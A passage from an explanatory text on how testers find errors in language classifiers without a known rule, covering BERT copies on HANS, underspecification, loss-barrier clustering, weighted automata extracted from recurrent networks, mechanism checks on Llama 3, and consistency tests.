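People can tell that the email network is wrong about the string 25.net only because they can write down the pattern of an email address. The orbit experiments also had a postulated law to compare with. Nobody can write down such a rule for whether one sentence implies another or whether a film review is favourable. For language tasks, developers usually have only people's labels on individual examples, and some of those are open to dispute. In one pair from MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, the first sentence states that 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the second attributes this to "the report". The pair is labelled as an implication, although the first sentence mentions no report.

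Testers can still compare several networks trained in the same way, extract a simplified version of a network, check whether a network reaches an answer by its usual mechanism, or change an input in ways that should not affect the answer. All four methods require human judgement, but they demand less from people than writing a full rule would.

### A hundred copies of one classifier

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on MNLI 100 times. The copies differed only in the initial weights of a small final classifier and in the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on held-out sentence pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of pairs on average.

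The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut, word overlap, is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first. In the pairs below, the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow, so a copy that relies on overlap gets every pair wrong.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
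|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
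| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50%. Over all five kinds together, the copies ranged from 5% to 55%.

In HANS, the template "The X mentioned the Y" determines the answer whoever X and Y are, so the tester has to be certain about only one small part of English and doesn't need a full theory of implication to write the pairs. But HANS covers only the shortcuts its makers thought of.

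D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace such differences to underspecification, meaning that the training data leave the rule open and copies of a model can fail in different ways. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which a misleading clue improves predictions on the training data. One image classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. Because the ink improves predictions on such images, every well-trained copy should use it and fail in the same way without it.

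D'Amour and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with five separately pretrained versions of a larger BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times. Held-out accuracy again stayed within about one percentage point. Its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was only 0.07, so picking the model with the highest held-out accuracy would have been a poor way to find the one that did best on HANS.

Small differences in test score can also be mostly luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT on a paraphrase task. Their test error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true error rates was only 0.21 points. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs.

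Comparing copies can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answers. If two copies disagree on whether the second sentence follows from the first, at least one of them is wrong. The copies that scored 0% and 66% on the first kind of pair in the table must disagree on about 66% of those pairs.

However, this comparison misses errors that the copies share. No copy scored above 4% on the passive sentences, so any two copies disagree on at most 8% of them and are both wrong on at least 92%. A tester who looked only for disagreement would conclude that passives were the safest of the five kinds. On the ordinary held-out pairs, all 100 copies differed from the dataset's label on 526 of the 9,815. The pair about hospital beds was one of these, so a person still has to decide whether the copies or the labels are wrong.

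### Sorting the copies by the geometry of their loss

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, sorted the same 100 copies without using the HANS sentences. They mixed the weights of two copies, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, in varying proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \quad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

They then measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary MNLI examples. For some pairs of copies, the mixtures did at least as well as the copies. For others, the loss rose between the two copies, which the researchers call a barrier.

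Their measure, the convexity gap, is the height of the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two copies. Suppose the loss at five equally spaced points is 0.40, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40. The loss never rises above its value at the two ends, so there is no barrier relative to the ends. But between the second and fourth points it rises from 0.30 to 0.40, so the convexity gap is 0.10.

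Grouping the copies by this measure gave two clusters:

| | Larger cluster (88 copies) | Smaller cluster (12 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on ordinary pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average accuracy on the word-overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The copies in the smaller cluster treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar, but they still scored 30%, which is worse than guessing. They were also more prone to another shortcut, treating every complete clause in the first sentence as true. Under this shortcut, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies that the artist slept.

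The clusters therefore show that copies follow different strategies, but researchers have to test the copies on chosen sentences to learn what the strategies are and which is better. The smaller cluster can be the better one. When Juneja and colleagues trained 48 copies to judge whether sentences are grammatical, one copy stood apart from the rest and did best on unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

The method may not work on other models either. Copies of RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer, did better on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters. For BERT, the plain distance between two copies' weights gave similar results to the convexity gap, so the barriers themselves may not be what matters.

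### Automata with probabilities

A tester can also inspect an extracted automaton when there is no rule to compare it with. The methods for small formal languages need some changes, because a text classifier has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and outputs probabilities. Researchers therefore often use weighted automata, which can spread their weight over several states at once.

As an invented example, suppose an automaton for film reviews has a "good so far" state and a "bad so far" state, and starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. The word "dull" moves 80% of the weight on the good state to the bad one and leaves the rest where it is. After reading "dull", the automaton has a weight of 0.1 on the good state and 0.9 on the bad one. If the good state predicts a favourable review with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.2, the overall prediction is $0.1 \times 0.9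 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$. For a text with words $w_1$ to $w_n$, the calculation is

$$I \cdot E_{w_1} \cdot E_{w_2} \cdots E_{w_n} \cdot F,$$

where $I$ holds the starting weights, $E_w$ is a table of how the word $w$ moves weight between states, and $F$ holds each state's prediction.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, build such automata from LSTMs. They record the network's prediction after every word, cluster the predictions into states with k-means, and count how often each word leads from one state to another. Most of these counts are zero. One of their datasets has 20,317 different words, and they estimate that about half appear at most twice, so few words occur in all 40 states. They fill the gaps with the word's effects in states with similar predictions, and let the automaton sometimes stay in its current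 state.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Fidelity with gaps filled evenly | Fidelity with the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news titles into seven topics | 81% | 60% | 84% |
| Recognising toxic comments | 90% | 86% | 94% |

On the news titles, the automaton disagrees with the network 16% of the time, and the network is wrong 19% of the time. A disagreement between them may therefore come from an error in extracting the automaton rather than from a mistake by the network.

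Part of the inaccuracy may come from defining states by the network's current prediction. A network might be equally undecided after "the film is" and "the film is not", in which case this method would put both in the same state. But adding "dull" to each should move the prediction in opposite directions, so the two beginnings need separate states by the Myhill–Nerode criterion.

*Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) clusters the network's state vectors instead, so the beginnings of two texts can end up in different states even if they have the same prediction. Each text becomes a sequence of cluster numbers. In one film review, the vectors after "film", "rival" and "live" belong to one cluster, and those from "fine" onwards belong to another. The method arranges all the sequences in a tree and merges branches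 that continue in similar ways with similar probabilities. On real datasets, the resulting automata had an average fidelity above 90%, compared with less than 60% for an earlier method whose automata had no probabilities.

Dong and colleagues also used their automata to detect adversarial texts, which are altered to make a network misclassify them. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) mentions another system used for this purpose, DeepStellar, which describes a recurrent network by its probabilities of moving between states.

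A probabilistic automaton can identify texts that take rare paths through the network's states, so detecting unusual behaviour does not require a rule for what makes a review favourable. But a rare path does not always lead to an error, and a network that has learned a shortcut may reach wrong answers by ordinary paths. *DeepSeer* (2023), which builds on DeepStellar, leaves it to a person to judge which behaviour is wrong, using a diagram of the states to debug the network.

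Wei and colleagues create adversarial texts by comparing the tables for individual words with ordinary word vectors, which represent a word's general meaning. If two words have nearly the same meaning but very different tables, replacing one with the other may change the network's answer when it should not.

### Whether a large automaton is a warning

When the exact rule is known, the size of an extracted automaton can prove that a network is wrong, as it did for the network trained on digits in order. Size can't provide this proof for a classifier of film reviews, because nobody knows how many states the right rule would need.

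The number of states also depends heavily on the researcher's choices. Wei and colleagues fix it in advance at 40 for news titles and 20 for comments. Dong and colleagues add clusters until the automaton reaches the fidelity the user requests, so asking for 99% produces a larger automaton than asking for 90%. Okudono and colleagues use a version of L* that adds a state when a row of the table is not a combination of existing rows. A real network's outputs never fit such combinations exactly, so Okudono and colleagues have to set a tolerance, and a stricter tolerance gives more states.

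It would be fairer to compare networks trained on the same task, using the same method and required fidelity. Even then, the larger automaton could belong to the better network. A network that reacts only to the last strongly positive or negative word needs very few states, and it needs more if it also tracks whether "not" has just appeared. Scattered mistakes add states too. An unexpectedly large automaton is therefore a reason to look at what the extra states do, but its size alone does not distinguish a complicated correct rule from a collection of errors.

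### Checking for the usual mechanism

Checking which internal mechanism a language model uses can help predict which of its answers are wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They identified a mechanism behind the model's correct answers to ordinary inputs, then checked whether the model also used it on an unfamiliar input.

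One task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". The right answer is Anna, the name that appears only once. The proposed mechanism first works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, then produces the name in that position. The main method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

1. Find the part of the model's internal vectors that holds the position. Copying this part from one sentence to another should change the answer as the proposed mechanism predicts.
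2. Give the model an unfamiliar sentence and note whether it answers with the first or the second name. Suppose it gives the first.
3. Copy the position from the unfamiliar sentence into several ordinary sentences that the model completes correctly.
4. Measure how reliably the model now gives the first name in those sentences as well.

If it usually does, the answer to the unfamiliar sentence probably came from the usual mechanism and is more likely to be right.

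Huang and colleagues compared this with two methods that don't require knowing the mechanism. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a linear classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt. The scores below measure how well each method ranks right answers above wrong ones, on the same scale as for the bracket predictor (0.5 for guessing).

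| Task and change | Llama's accuracy before and after | Model's own probability (best version) | Linear classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price between two limits? New currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which name completes the sentence? Names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, with different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
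| Multiple-choice exam questions, with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, with greater length | 97%, 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On unchanged inputs, the linear classifier often did as well as counterfactual simulation or better. On the price task, it scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. But the linear classifier had apparently learned signs of correctness that stopped working when the inputs changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings where Huang and colleagues changed the inputs. Its advantage was small on the exam questions. These range from law to algebra and have little in common except their format, so the researchers could describe only a small part of the mechanism.

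An internal feature can control the answer and still predict errors poorly. Huang and colleagues found such features in the model's earlier layers and suggest that the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

The scores may also overstate how practical the method is, because errors are usually rarer than right answers. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and the threshold flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the method flags 40 wrong and 190 right, so about five in six of its warnings are false.

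Counterfactual simulation can detect when a model departs from its usual mechanism on a new input, without needing the right answer to that input. People must label the ordinary examples and propose the mechanism. The method also treats that mechanism as the standard, which is a serious limitation for detecting brittle rules. A copy of BERT that relies on word overlap would presumably use the same mechanism on ordinary pairs, where it usually works, and on pairs with the subject and object swapped, where it fails. The method would then rate the wrong answers as reliable.

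### Changes that should not alter the answer

A consistency test does not require knowing how the model works. The tester changes an input in a way that should leave the right answer the same, then compares the model's two answers. If they differ, at least one is wrong. If a share $c$ of all tested pairs receive conflicting answers, at least $c/2$ of the answers are wrong. For example, conflicts in 20% of pairs mean that at least 10% of the answers are wrong, even if nobody knows which ones.

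In Huang and colleagues' experiments, rewording the sentences in the task with names lowered Llama's accuracy from 98% to 71%. Typing errors lowered its accuracy on the price task from 96% to 80%, and different symbols for the answer options lowered it on the exam questions from 65% to 60%. If the reworded sentences contained the same names as the originals, at least 27% of the answers must have changed, which a tester could have noticed without labels. The researchers deliberately chose changes that reduced accuracy, so these figures are not estimates of the effect of a typical rewording. The model is also small and two years old, and current models may be much more consistent.

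A model can pass every consistency test and still be wrong, for example by giving the same answer to every input. A classifier that relies on word overlap gives the same answer when words are reordered, which helps if the meaning stays the same but causes errors if the new order reverses who did what. Tests therefore also need to include changes that should alter the answer, such as swapping the subject and object.

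People have to decide which changes should matter, and this can be difficult even for experts. D'Amour and colleagues studied 15 recurrent networks that predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. All scored similarly on the ordinary test. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. They expected these changes to have little effect on the predictions of a network that relied on the patient's physiology, but to alter those of a network that relied on hospital routines. Performance fell and varied more between networks.

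But kidney function does vary over the day, and the removed blood tests contain some information about the patient's health, so a good network might also change some of its predictions. This is a weaker explanation for the differences between networks. When the same changes were made to the inputs of two LSTMs that differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. At least one of them must give the wrong weight to the time of day or the choice of tests, although the experiment does not show which.
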